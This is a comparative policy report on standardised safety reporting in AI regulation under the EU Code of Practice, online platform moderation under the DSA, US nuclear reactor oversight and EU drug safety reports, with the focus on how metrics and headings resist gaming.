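The rest of measure 7.3 covers safeguards. The developer lists its safety measures, explains why they can withstand attempts to defeat them, and states their limitations. It also describes its cybersecurity and the kinds of attacker it intends to keep out. The Code doesn't require a failure rate for any safeguard.

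### Outside assessment and updates

Measure 7.4 requires a developer to supply any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. A developer that used independent evaluators for its model tests must explain its choice of evaluators, and one that used none must explain why the Code's conditions for doing without them applied. This is an improvement on a report that only the company's own staff have seen. The Code requires evaluators to have no financial or managerial dependence on the developer, but a company can still avoid those it expects to be harsh.

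Measure 7.5 calls for information on developments that could change how anyone should manage the risks. One of the Code's examples is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for humans to read, which would weaken any safeguard that relies on reading it. Prescribed metrics would probably not capture a development of this kind until someone had thought to define one for it.

The update rules in measure 7.6 combine events with a calendar. A developer must revise its report when it has reason to think that its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident, a near miss or a material change in what the model can do. If it is about to release a deliberate change to the model that triggers an update, it has to finish the new assessment first. For its most capable models on the market, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless one of three exceptions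 applies:

- the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report
- the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model, for every risk the developer has identified

The developer initially decides whether an exception applies. It could skip an update because it planned to release a better model in three weeks, and the Code has no specific rule for what happens if that release is delayed.

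The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must immediately send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Developers publish a summary for the public only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

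### Why the drafters left metrics out

The Code's drafters decided against prescribing metrics. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says not to expect key performance indicators in the final version, and that the draft "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead.

The drafters wanted rules that would withstand attempts at circumvention, and thought that avoiding "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics" would help. This is a sensible application of Goodhart's law, but it lets each company choose a test that favours it. The drafters seem to have relied on detailed explanations and expert readers to catch this.

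That requires many expert readers. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. If 15 companies each updated one report every six months, the AI Office would receive 30 long reports a year, each with its own tests and thresholds. In a statement published with the final European Commission chapter, the lead drafters supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed its approach.

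### The Model Documentation Form

The same Code contains a much more rigid document, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. All providers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, have to keep technical documentation, and the Commission's chapter on transparency sets out how signatories do this. The form has tick boxes, set units and recommended word counts, such as about 20 words for a model's architecture and about 400 for its training process.

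The form sets different levels of precision for different readers. The AI Office can ask for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, to at least two significant figures. Companies that build on the model and national authorities see only a range, such as 50 to 100 billion. For training computation, the AI Office gets two significant figures and national authorities get the order of magnitude.

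The form prescribes which quantities developers must report, but not how to measure computation and energy. The AI Act allows the Commission to set methods for measuring and calculating these quantities by a further legal act. Until it does, developers must describe their own methods in separate boxes marked "Measurement methodology".

If a developer's chips used 10,000 megawatt-hours to train a model, and cooling and other data-centre overheads used another 2,000, the developer could enter either 1.0×10⁴ or 1.2×10⁴, both with the required two significant figures. The gap would be larger if it also had to decide whether to count failed training runs. The developer also chooses both the task and the hardware for measuring the computation a model needs to answer users. If one company measures the computation for generating 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models produce) and another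 measures it for 10,000, their figures may differ about tenfold simply because of that choice.

The form does require each developer to disclose its method beside the number, so readers can see why two figures differ. This is an easy remedy when a regulator isn't ready to prescribe a single method, but it works less well for comparing many companies at once.

The form's numerical fields record a model's size, data, computation and energy, which are weak evidence of whether the model is safe. For risks, which are harder to measure, the EU requires set headings instead of fixed metrics. The form also isn't a periodic report, since a developer keeps it up to date and gives authorities the parts meant for them on request.

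### Signatories and the first requests for information

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta wasn't on the list. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had announced before the first signatures that it wouldn't sign.

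A company that stays out of the Code must still obey the AI Act and prove its compliance some other way, so its evidence might not even follow the Code's headings. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that opts out of one chapter loses the easier way of proving compliance on the subjects that chapter covers.

The AI Office could do little to enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand technical documentation, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory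 Powers* to 29 August.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and reportedly went to recipients including developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links the figure of more than 30 to safety and security measures. It reported in October that the Commission was reviewing the replies, and noted that a request doesn't establish that a company has broken the law.

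The safety questions overlap with what a Model Report should already contain, but the AI Office chooses them and can put the same question to several developers. If the answers are inadequate, it can test the model itself. These powers could partly offset the freedom the Code gives developers, who have less reason to choose a flattering test if officials may run a different one. Testing a model won't settle claims about a company's internal practices, though, and for those the office would need records.

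### Online platforms: from free-form reports to fixed tables

The EU has gone much further with social networks and other online platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to publish reports on their content moderation decisions, such as removing posts or suspending accounts. Most report once a year, but platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months.

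The DSA specified from the start what platforms had to report, including the number of user complaints and the error rate of automated moderation. But platforms initially designed their own reports, which covered different periods and could group violations under each platform's own rules. A reader comparing hate speech removals on two platforms might find that neither report had a category called hate speech.

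Implementing Regulation 2024/2835, which the Commission adopted in November 2024, replaced this with a fixed format. The platforms fill in common tables on orders from national authorities, notices from users, moderation on their own initiative, complaints, automated tools and moderation staff. They use a shared list of categories, such as scams, violence and the protection of minors, and publish the tables in machine-readable form. The largest platforms report on the half-years ending in June and December. They began collecting data in the new format on 1 July 2025, and their first harmonised reports were due in early 2026.

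Because of these tables, the largest platforms now all cover the same periods, and readers can see when a platform omits an embarrassing row. The figures are comparable only if the platforms count in similar ways, and an older EU database with common fields offers some evidence on whether they do.

### What common fields produced in practice

Since September 2023, the largest platforms have had to send the Commission a record of nearly every decision to restrict content or an account. The records go into the public DSA Transparency Database. Each one has fields for the type of restriction, the rule the user broke, the type of content, the relevant dates, and whether software detected the problem or made the decision.

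In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) audited the database's first 100 days. They took all 353.12 million records from eight large social media platforms and compared the volume of decisions, the reasons for them, the restrictions, the delays and the use of automation. They then checked the database against the platforms' own transparency reports.

The platforms had only partly followed the database's structure, and a considerable share of the data was inconsistent. X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. The companies were not solely to blame, since the audit also found that the database's structure didn't fully suit what platforms needed to report. When no category fits a decision, even conscientious companies have to improvise, and they may do so in different ways.

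Even a simple field, such as whether moderation was automated, can produce data that is hard to interpret. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2024) analysed 156 million records from two months. Most showed automated detection and decisions, but X reported using only non-automated methods. The database accepted X's entries, although X's transparency report from that autumn described software that automatically detected violations of its rules. X may have made an error or used "automated" more narrowly than its competitors did.

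The same study found that TikTok reported more than 350 times as many moderation decisions per user as X. Some of this gap may be real, because the two platforms carry different content and have different rules, but some could come from how each company counts decisions. For example, a platform that suspends an account with 500 posts could record one decision or 501. A company that counts each post separately will look far more active without protecting anyone better. The totals alone don't show how much each explanation contributes.

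*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) combined a legal analysis with a study of 131 million records from November 2023. It acknowledged some gains in transparency but concluded that the structure of the database still left platforms a lot of discretion. Platforms had to fill in common fields, so they no longer chose what to report on, but they could still largely decide how to classify and count it.

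All three studies cover the database's first months, when start-up problems were likely. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) covers a later and longer period, with 1.58 billion records from the eight months around the 2024 European Parliament elections. The problems researchers had noted earlier remained. This data also predates the new reporting templates, so it can't show whether the templates' more detailed instructions have helped.

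The study found no significant change in recorded moderation during the elections, which should have been a good test of the database's usefulness because platforms might be expected to moderate differently during a campaign. It couldn't determine whether the platforms had made no adjustments or the database's structure had hidden them. Comparing the database with the platforms' published reports wouldn't settle this, because the platforms wrote both. Someone would have to reclassify a sample of the original moderation decisions under one set of rules.

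## Nuclear power: quarterly indicators with thresholds and inspection

American nuclear plants have much less freedom over their safety figures than Europe's online platforms do. Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run since April 2000, the NRC sets the formula for each figure, the values that count as a warning, and roughly what it will do when a plant crosses one. This is the strictest of the five degrees of standardisation set out earlier.

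The Reactor Oversight Process replaced a grading system that had a reputation for being inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The old grades came only about once every two years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, whereas every reactor now gets a rating each quarter. The rating combines performance indicators from the plant's own records with NRC inspectors' findings.

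### What a plant files each quarter

Plants file their data by the 21st of the month after each quarter ends. They follow a guideline called NEI 99-02, which the NRC produces jointly with the industry's trade body, according to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*. The seventh revision, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), defines 17 indicators. A plant is Green on an indicator until its result crosses the White threshold.

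| Indicator | White | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned rapid shutdowns per 7,000 operating hours | Over 3.0 | Over 6.0 | Over 25.0 |
| Unplanned power changes per 7,000 operating hours | Over 6.0 | None | None |
| Unplanned rapid shutdowns with complications | Over 1 | None | None |
| Failures of a safety system's function | Over 5 or 6, by reactor type | None | None |
| Performance index for each of five safety systems (added yearly risk of core damage) | Over 1 in 1,000,000 | Over 1 in 100,000 | Over 1 in 10,000 |
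| Radioactivity in the coolant, as a share of the permitted limit | Over 50% | Over 100% | None |
| Coolant leakage, as a share of the permitted limit | Over 50% | Over 100% | None |
| Performance in emergency drills | Under 90% | Under 70% | None |
| Key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill | Under 80% | Under 60% | None |
| Reliability of the public warning system | Under 94% | Under 90% | None |
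| Lapses in controlling workers' radiation exposure | Over 2 | Over 5 | None |
| Lapses in controlling radioactive releases | Over 1 | Over 3 | None |
| Security equipment index | Over 0.080 | None | None |

The NRC has since replaced the warning-system indicator with one on the readiness of emergency facilities and equipment.

For the rate indicators, each plant reports the underlying counts, such as shutdowns and operating hours, so anyone can recalculate the rate. Reporting is formally voluntary, but every plant takes part, according to the NRC's *Changes to the Unplanned Scram and Unplanned Scram with Loss of Normal* (2000). A federal rule requires any data a plant submits to be complete and accurate.

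If a plant discovers a mistake that doesn't change the indicator's colour, it can correct the figure in its next quarterly report. If the correction crosses a threshold, the plant should send an amended report as soon as practical. The plant has to explain revisions and threshold crossings in a comment field, which the NRC publishes with the data.

### Counting shutdowns

The rapid shutdown of a reactor is called a scram, and operators or automatic systems usually do it by inserting control rods that stop the chain reaction. A scram isn't an accident, but an unplanned one means that something has upset the plant and its safety systems may have to respond. The indicator is

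value = (unplanned scrams in the previous four quarters × 7,000) / (critical hours in the previous four quarters)

A reactor is "critical" when it sustains a chain reaction. A reactor that runs about 80% of the time is critical for roughly 7,000 hours a year, so the number of scrams per 7,000 critical hours is close to the number in a typical year of operation.

Suppose a reactor has 2 unplanned scrams in 8,000 critical hours. The indicator's value is 2 × 7,000 / 8,000 = 1.75, which is Green because it is below 3.0. A third scram in the same hours would raise the value to 2.6, still Green, and a fourth would raise it to 3.5, which is White. The reactor would reach Yellow at seven scrams and Red at 29, which is more than one every two weeks.

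The four-quarter window prevents a plant from hiding one bad quarter. In the guideline's example, a reactor's value rises from 2.4 in one quarter to 4.1 in the next after two scrams, and those scrams stay in the calculation for a year.

If a reactor has run for fewer than 2,400 hours, the NRC displays "N/A" instead of a value, because a single scram could turn the indicator White. For example, one scram in 2,000 hours gives a value of 3.5. The plant still has to report the scram and the hours.

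The guideline counts scrams caused by equipment failure, human error or a false signal. It also counts an unintended scram during a procedure that was likely to cause one. It excludes scrams that are part of a planned test or that complete a planned shutdown from 35% power or less under normal procedures.

A plant could still exploit the cutoffs in precise rules. The indicator for unplanned power changes counts changes of more than 20% of full power that begin less than 72 hours after the plant discovers a problem. A plant that finds a fault and waits 73 hours to reduce power would generally not have to count the change. Waiting may be sensible because it gives staff time to prepare, or it may only keep the figure down. The guideline treats power changes as a possible early sign of risky events, not as risky in themselves, which may be why this indicator has no Yellow or Red threshold.

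### What each colour triggers

Inspection findings get the same four colours as the indicators, and the NRC intends a threshold crossing to mean much the same and lead to a similar response in either case. The NRC uses both to place each reactor in one of the five columns of its Action Matrix. The column names below come from the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), and the responses partly from Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024).

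| Column | How a reactor gets there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee Response | Everything is Green | Baseline inspections only |
| 2. Regulatory Response | White results | The regional office inspects further |
| 3. Degraded Performance | A Yellow result | The regional office increases its scrutiny again |
| 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | A Red result, or serious problems in several areas or over a long period | Headquarters gets involved |
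| 5. Unacceptable Performance | Performance the NRC considers unacceptable | It can order the plant to shut down |

An operator can't avoid the extra inspection by waiting for an old scram to drop out of the four-quarter window. If an indicator returns to Green before the NRC completes the inspection, the NRC issues a "parallel" finding of the original colour, which keeps the reactor in its column.

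Fixed responses also limit the regulator. Officials need approval from the NRC's top manager to depart from the matrix, and the manager must inform the commissioners. This makes it harder for officials to ignore a bad figure, the temptation that Goodhart described.

### Settling disputes about what counts

If a plant and the NRC disagree about whether an event counts under the guideline, they first try to settle it with the agency's regional office. If that fails, the question goes to a working group of NRC and industry representatives as a "frequently asked question", or FAQ. Despite the name, many of these questions are about a single event at a single plant. Once the group approves an answer and the NRC posts it online, the answer becomes part of the guideline.

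By December 2007 the *Archived FAQs* (2007) ran to 170 pages. In one case the utility PSEG cited the words "while critical" in the definition to argue that a scram shouldn't count, because a dropped control rod had stopped the chain reaction before the operators acted. In 2011 the working group decided that a scram at the Robinson plant didn't count as "complicated". Other answers led to changes in the guideline's general instructions.

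New counting rules apply from a stated date, and plants don't have to recalculate figures that followed the rules in force at the time. This is fair to the plants, but it can cause a break in a trend for reasons unrelated to safety. The guideline reduces this problem by listing every revision, so readers can check whether a definition changed.

The procedure's obvious weakness is that the industry helps write the rules for counting its own failures. But when one plant makes a clever argument about a rule, the answer is public and binds all the others. If the AI developer in the code-review example asked whether a brief look counted as a review, the answer would also bind its competitors, who could no longer each choose their own.

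### Would operators hesitate to shut down a reactor?

An operator who sees trouble developing can scram the reactor by hand without waiting for the automatic system. Soon after the process began, some industry representatives objected that counting manual scrams could send operators the wrong message. An operator who knew that one more scram would turn the indicator White might hesitate during an event that called for one, and the indicator would then make the plant more dangerous.

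The NRC responded with a six-month trial. From October 2000, 21 reactors also reported a new measure, "unplanned reactor shutdowns", which avoided the word "scram". It counted any unplanned shutdown that operators or automatic systems completed within 15 minutes of starting it. The NRC set no thresholds for the new measure and kept rating the reactors on the existing indicator, so volunteers had little reason to manipulate the trial figures. The NRC planned to compare the two sets of data and check whether plants could report accurately, whether the burden had changed, and whether the new measure had unintended consequences of its own.

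Most manual scrams would still have counted under the new definition, so the change was partly in wording. It would also have created a new cutoff, because a shutdown that took 16 minutes wouldn't have counted. The NRC published the outcome in *Results of the Pilot Test of the Proposed Changes* (2002), and the 2013 guideline still counts manual scrams.

Excluding manual scrams would have let operators keep a scram out of the figures by pressing the button just before the automatic system acted. The threshold is also high enough that, for a reactor running 8,000 hours a year, the first three scrams don't change the indicator's colour, so an operator has little reason to hesitate unless the plant has already had several that year. The guideline also excludes shutdowns in anticipation of outside threats such as tornadoes and range fires, so these precautions don't count against a plant.

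### Why the NRC replaced its measure of unavailability

One of the original indicators measured the share of time that important safety systems, such as emergency generators and cooling pumps, were unavailable. The NRC replaced it with the Mitigating System Performance Index, whose design suggests that the old measure was flawed.

A percentage of time out of service gives an hour without a vital pump the same weight as an hour without a minor one. It also misses a pump that is always recorded as available but fails to start, and it can discourage maintenance, because a pump is out of service during maintenance. The index instead estimates how much a system's unavailability and unreliability, compared with baseline values, add to the chance of reactor core damage. If extra maintenance makes a pump more reliable, that improvement can offset the added time out of service.

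The old measure was also unreliable for faults that stay hidden until a test. Suppose engineers test a pump every 30 days and it fails a test. It could have broken at any time since the previous one. If the plant assumes it broke halfway between the two tests, that failure adds 360 hours of unavailability, and most of the figure is a guess. In 2002 the NRC circulated a draft of the index that left out these estimated hours and counted only the time needed to restore the equipment.

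These improvements made the measure harder to check. Anyone can quickly recalculate a scram rate, but the index relies on a risk model of the particular plant, and revising that model can change the index's value. The guideline requires plants to describe, in their own words, any change to the index's coefficients.

The index also has gaps. Another 2002 draft from the NRC left four kinds of problem to inspectors:

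- several components failing at the same time
- one cause disabling more than one component
- faults that routine tests can't reveal
- failures of parts that don't move or switch during normal use

Faults shared by backup systems can be very serious. A plant may have two backup pumps so that it stays safe if one fails, but the second pump is little help if both contain the same faulty part.

### What inspectors add

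The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and specialists from its regional offices also visit. They check the plant's figures and look for problems the figures don't cover.

A scram is easy to verify because plants must notify the NRC separately when the reactor's shutdown system activates, and resident inspectors would probably hear about it anyway. Drill results depend more on judgement, so they are probably easier to inflate.

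For 25 years inspectors followed a separate procedure to verify the indicators. According to the NRC's staff, it produced very few violations or findings. Most of those concerned errors in validating and reporting data, and very few changed an indicator's colour in a way that moved a reactor to another column. The simplest explanation is that the figures were mostly accurate. Plants may have been careful partly because they expected inspectors to check the figures, so this doesn't prove that the checks were unnecessary.

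Inspectors also find physical and organisational problems. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), an NRC employee says, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." None of the 17 indicators measures how well a plant finds and fixes its own faults, but inspectors recorded 972 findings on this in the latest ten years the staff reviewed. Only 12 of those findings were White.

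Findings are less consistent than indicators because they depend on the inspector. The number of Green findings used to vary widely between NRC regions, and the gap peaked in 2013. The agency gave inspectors new guidance and training in 2015, and the gap then narrowed. But the staff still thinks the test for recording a minor problem is open to subjective interpretation, and the effect of a single round of training fades as inspectors leave.

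### Nearly everything is Green

If almost every plant is Green on almost every indicator, the indicators may no longer provide much information. In 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the best column and the other five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The average number of White-or-worse indicators per year was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014.

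The NRC's staff replies that the plants have become safer. There have been about half as many scrams per year since 2020 as in the first five years, despite a slight recent rise. "Precursors" (events or faults that the NRC judges to have raised the risk of an accident) have fallen by about 60%. Precursors are the better evidence, because the NRC classifies them itself and its criteria have stayed fairly consistent. White or worse inspection findings also fell by about 70%, though part of that drop came from a change to the security thresholds.

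A rough calculation supports the staff's view. Suppose scrams happen at random and a reactor runs for 8,000 hours a year. If it averages one scram a year, it has about a 1.9% chance of having four or more, which would turn the indicator White. If it averages half a scram, the chance is about 0.2%. Halving the number of scrams therefore removes about 90% of the White results for that indicator, so an 86% fall across all indicators could happen without any gaming.

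But the same calculation supports the critics. The first reactor scrams twice as often as the second, yet it is Green about 98% of the time, so the colour rarely distinguishes them. The exact count for a single year is only slightly more useful, because the worse reactor will have no scrams in 37% of years and the better one will have two or more in 9%. A regulator would need many years of data to say confidently which reactor was worse.

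The indicator is still useful, because a plant that suddenly had five scrams would get attention. But it would be a mistake to treat Green as proof that a plant is well run, or to rank plants by the indicator.

In 2025, NRC staff began a review meant to produce a new set of indicators that covered more of each safety area, with inspections adjusted to fill the remaining gaps. The staff soon abandoned the full revision after concluding that it wouldn't bring the expected benefits. The industry had argued that the NRC could already get the plant data it needed without new indicators. The staff decided to review the existing indicators case by case from January 2026, and turned to cutting inspections.

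### Fewer inspections from 2025

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 and President Trump's May 2025 executive order pushed the NRC to reduce the burden of oversight. From July 2025, inspectors aimed for the minimum number of checks that each procedure allowed instead of the average. In February 2026, the staff proposed larger cuts. Together with the earlier changes and separate plans for security, these would reduce baseline inspection at a typical site from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, a fall of 38%.

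In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) of 25 March, the commissioners approved most of the staff's proposal. They kept a team inspection of how plants find and fix problems, which the staff had wanted to fold into other work, but made it smaller and less frequent. They also went further than the staff on engineering, replacing a proposed yearly inspection of 175 hours with one every three years.

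The separate procedure for verifying indicators is among those the staff proposed to end. Inspectors will check the figures during other work, with more discretion over what to look at, and will verify the emergency-drill figures every two years. The staff argued that the old procedure took more time than its safety value justified, which is easy to believe for scrams.

Still, the NRC is using good indicator results as one reason to inspect less, while reducing the checks that make those results trustworthy. Its staff acknowledged that with fewer deep inspections, they could miss hidden faults and notice declining performance later. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed Nilsen to Japan's Fukushima disaster, which followed years of collusion between government and the plant's operator, including "self-inspections" that overlooked problems. The comparison is limited because American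 plants will keep their resident inspectors.

Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) of 26 January, several White results together no longer put a reactor in Column 3. White findings that the plant itself identifies no longer count in the Action Matrix, although inspectors still follow them up. This rewards plants for looking for their own faults, but it also gives them a reason to claim that they found a problem first. The commissioners told the staff to define clearly what "licensee-identified" means.

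The NRC has also made it harder to record a Green finding. The staff's proposal required a problem to have had an actual impact, such as a scram or a safety system that couldn't work. The final rules add numerical thresholds and standard questions early in the process to make decisions more objective, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Inspectors should now agree more often, but a fault that hasn't yet disabled anything may not appear in a public report.

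The staff plans to finish assessing the new system by December 2028, and the commissioners have said that they could restore inspections if safety declines significantly. The assessment will have to account for the new rules, because fewer findings could result from safer plants, fewer inspection hours, or the higher bar for recording a problem. Scrams and precursors will be better guides to safety, provided the NRC doesn't redefine them too.

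## Medicines: a fixed report structure with no fixed safety score

Drug regulators take nearly the opposite approach to the NRC. They require a long report with numbered sections and standard tables, but they set no overall safety score and no threshold that would move a drug's rating from Green to White. The report ends with the company's written judgement on whether the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks.

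Companies keep reporting after a drug reaches the market because clinical trials miss many side effects. Trials often leave out frail patients and people who need other drugs, and they involve far fewer people than later use the drug. If a side effect affects one patient in 20,000, there is about an 86% chance that trials with 3,000 patients will produce no cases.

The format comes from the ICH, an international body through which drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common rules. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses it in the European Union, and its *ICH guideline E2C (R2) on periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER)* (2013) explains what each section should contain. The EU still calls the report by its older name, periodic safety update report.

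### What the report contains

| Sections | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The drug, where it is on sale, recent safety actions and changes to safety information | Short descriptions |
| 5 | How many people have taken it | Estimates, with the method |
| 6 | Harmful events | Tables, with no analysis |
| 7–14 | Trials, other studies, published research and late news | Summaries |
| 15 | Signals (evidence of a possible new risk) | A table of open and closed signals |
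| 16 | Evaluation of signals and risks | Prose, with figures where available |
| 17 | Benefits | Prose |
| 18–19 | Benefits weighed against risks, and proposed actions | A reasoned judgement |
| 20 | Appendices | Tables and reference documents |

On the five-degree scale, the medicines report is a set of required headings with some defined data fields. A company should keep every heading and say when it has nothing to report under one, so it can't quietly drop a topic. It may adapt the sample tables, so the format isn't completely fixed.

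Some of the counting rules are strict. If a doctor or patient volunteers a report of harm, the company normally has to count it as an adverse reaction, because the person who sent it presumably suspected the drug. The company can't remove the case from the table by arguing that something else made the patient ill, though it can argue this later in the report. For clinical trials, the table covers serious events among all the patients, including those on a placebo. If strokes are equally common among patients on the drug and patients on the placebo, the drug probably isn't causing them. The company has to explain any exclusions.

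The table for drugs on the market shows an interval count, which covers the period since the last report, next to a cumulative count, which covers the drug's whole life. Suppose a ten-year-old drug has 60 reports of liver failure, 12 of them from the past six months. That is 20% of the reports in 5% of the time. Whether this is alarming depends on how much the drug was used. If sales soared and 20% of all use also fell in those six months, the number of reports relative to use hasn't changed. The cumulative count also gives a company less reason to hold a bad case back until after the cut-off date, because the case would appear in the next report and stay in the total permanently.

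The company should estimate patient numbers the same way each time. If it changes its method, it should give the results of both methods in that report. The invented AI developer could raise its review rate from 40% to 70% by starting to count brief looks as reviews. A similar rule would take little effort to follow and would show its readers both figures.

### A shared vocabulary for side effects

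Companies generally code harmful events with MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. Each event gets a "preferred term", such as headache, and each term belongs to a broad class, such as nervous system disorders. Without a common dictionary, one company might record "fainting", another "syncope" and a third "collapse", and a search for any one word would miss the other two.

The dictionary standardises the names of events but doesn't determine which events belong together. In the guideline's sample table, a raised liver enzyme level appears under "Investigations", the class for test results. Someone looking for liver damage only among diseases of the liver would miss it. Standard searches gather related terms from several classes, but the company still chooses how to search when it evaluates a signal. It should list the terms it used, so an assessor can try a wider set.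 It also has to state which version of the dictionary it used, because a new one normally comes out twice a year.

The signal table is probably the easiest part of the report for AI regulators to copy. For each signal, it gives the date the company noticed it, the source, the main evidence, whether the evaluation is still open, and what the company did. A reader can therefore see whether a concern has been open for years. The guideline's example includes Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. After four convincing reports within six months of approval, the imaginary company added a warning to its safety information, wrote to cancer doctors and planned a survey to check whether the letter had worked.

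However, a signal enters the table only once the company has decided to evaluate it further. A company that ignores early evidence has nothing to list, much as a Californian AI developer that carries out no assessment has nothing to summarise. EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, partly remedies this for medicines because EMA and national regulators must monitor it themselves. Companies supply reports to the database, so it isn't wholly independent of them, but they don't control the search for patterns.

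### When reports are due

The schedule for a drug's safety reports starts from its "international birth date", the day any company first received approval, anywhere in the world, for a product with that active substance. Each report covers data up to a cut-off date called the data lock point. When countries use the same dates, a company can send the same report to their regulators, who can then all review the same evidence.

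The company has 70 days after the cut-off to submit a report that covers a year or less, and 90 days if it covers longer. A yearly report with a cut-off of 30 June is therefore due by 8 September. The section on late news covers important findings made between the cut-off and submission. Urgent safety information, such as evidence that a drug is causing deaths, has to go through a faster channel because it shouldn't wait ten weeks.

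*Predicting the submission frequency of periodic safety update reports* describes the fixed schedule the EU used before 2012. Companies reported every six months for two years, then every year for two years, then every three years. That produced eight reports in a drug's first ten years, however risky the drug was.

The EU publishes a list that sets the frequency, cut-off date and submission date of safety reports for each active substance it covers. Two committees decide the dates after consulting EMA's safety committee, according to EMA. The list, which EMA updates every month, is legally binding and overrides both the standard cycle and any frequency in a product's own licence, according to EMA's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)*. California, by contrast, lets an AI developer choose another "reasonable" schedule for itself.

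How often a report is due depends partly on how well regulators understand the drug's risks. A familiar, low-risk drug may need a report only every few years, but approval for a new disease or a new group of patients can shorten the interval again. Regulators can also require much more frequent reporting than usual. According to EMA's *Report on pharmacovigilance tasks*, the makers of COVID-19 vaccines had to send monthly safety summaries for at least six months after approval, and less often once more data were available. The report also mentions a new statistical tool that helps officials choose the frequency for each substance.

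### One assessment for all companies

Many companies may sell the same substance under different names. Each writes its own report, but the common cut-off date lets EU regulators assess all the reports together in a "single assessment".

Suppose five companies sell the same painkiller and each receives two reports of a rare blood disorder in a year. Each company might reasonably dismiss its two cases as coincidence, but an assessor who sees all ten is much more likely to investigate. The assessor also has to check for duplicates, since a hospital might have reported the same patient to two companies.

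In 2025, EMA's safety committee issued 906 recommendations on periodic reports, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*. About a third (302) came from single assessments. Of those, 257 covered only nationally licensed products, so without a joint procedure each country might have had to examine the same substance separately.

### Why regulators don't rank drugs by their reports

A league table of side effects would be badly misleading. The table below compares three invented drugs that can all cause liver injury. Drug A is very popular, drug B is new and often in the news, and doctors have used drug C for so long that they rarely report its side effects.

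| Drug | Patients | Actual injuries | Share reported | Reports | Reports per 100,000 patients | Actual injuries per 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000,000 | 200 | 10% | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 100,000 | 20 | 60% | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| C | 200,000 | 80 | 5% | 4 | 2 | 40 |

Drug C is the most dangerous of the three, but drug A has the most reports and drug B has the most reports per patient. Ranking them by raw counts reverses the true order. Dividing by the number of patients helps, but it can't correct for differences in how readily doctors report. In practice, nobody could fill in the columns needed to correct the ranking, because the actual number of injuries is unknown.

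A prescribed metric with a threshold might make this worse. If the maker of drug B shut its safety hotline and the share of injuries reported fell from 60% to 5%, its reported injury rate would drop from 12 per 100,000 to 1 without preventing any injuries. In Campbell's example, police officers similarly improved their clearance rate by not recording complaints.

EudraVigilance received 1.8 million reports in 2020 and 3.5 million in 2021. The number rose mainly because huge numbers of people received new COVID-19 vaccines under intense scrutiny, not because Europe's medicines had become twice as dangerous. EMA concluded that the vast majority of side effects were mild or moderate and short-lived. The monitoring also quickly identified a very rare and serious clotting disorder, so the reports were valuable even though their total was close to meaningless as a safety score.

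Whether a drug should stay on the market depends on its benefits as well as its harms, so even a perfect count of injuries wouldn't settle the question. Suppose a drug prevents 50 heart attacks and causes 5 severe bleeds for every 10,000 patients. It does more good than harm unless one bleed is at least as bad as ten heart attacks. For patients with a tenth of the heart attack risk, the same drug prevents only 5 heart attacks and still causes 5 bleeds. A regulator could set a rule for how many heart attacks one bleed counts as, but it would need another rule for nearly every combination of benefit and harm.

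The guideline therefore standardises how a company justifies its conclusion without prescribing the conclusion. For each approved use, the company should name the most important benefits and risks, explain how it weighed them, and describe how uncertainty affects its conclusion. It may calculate a formal score if it summarises the method, but it must leave cost-effectiveness out of the evaluation.

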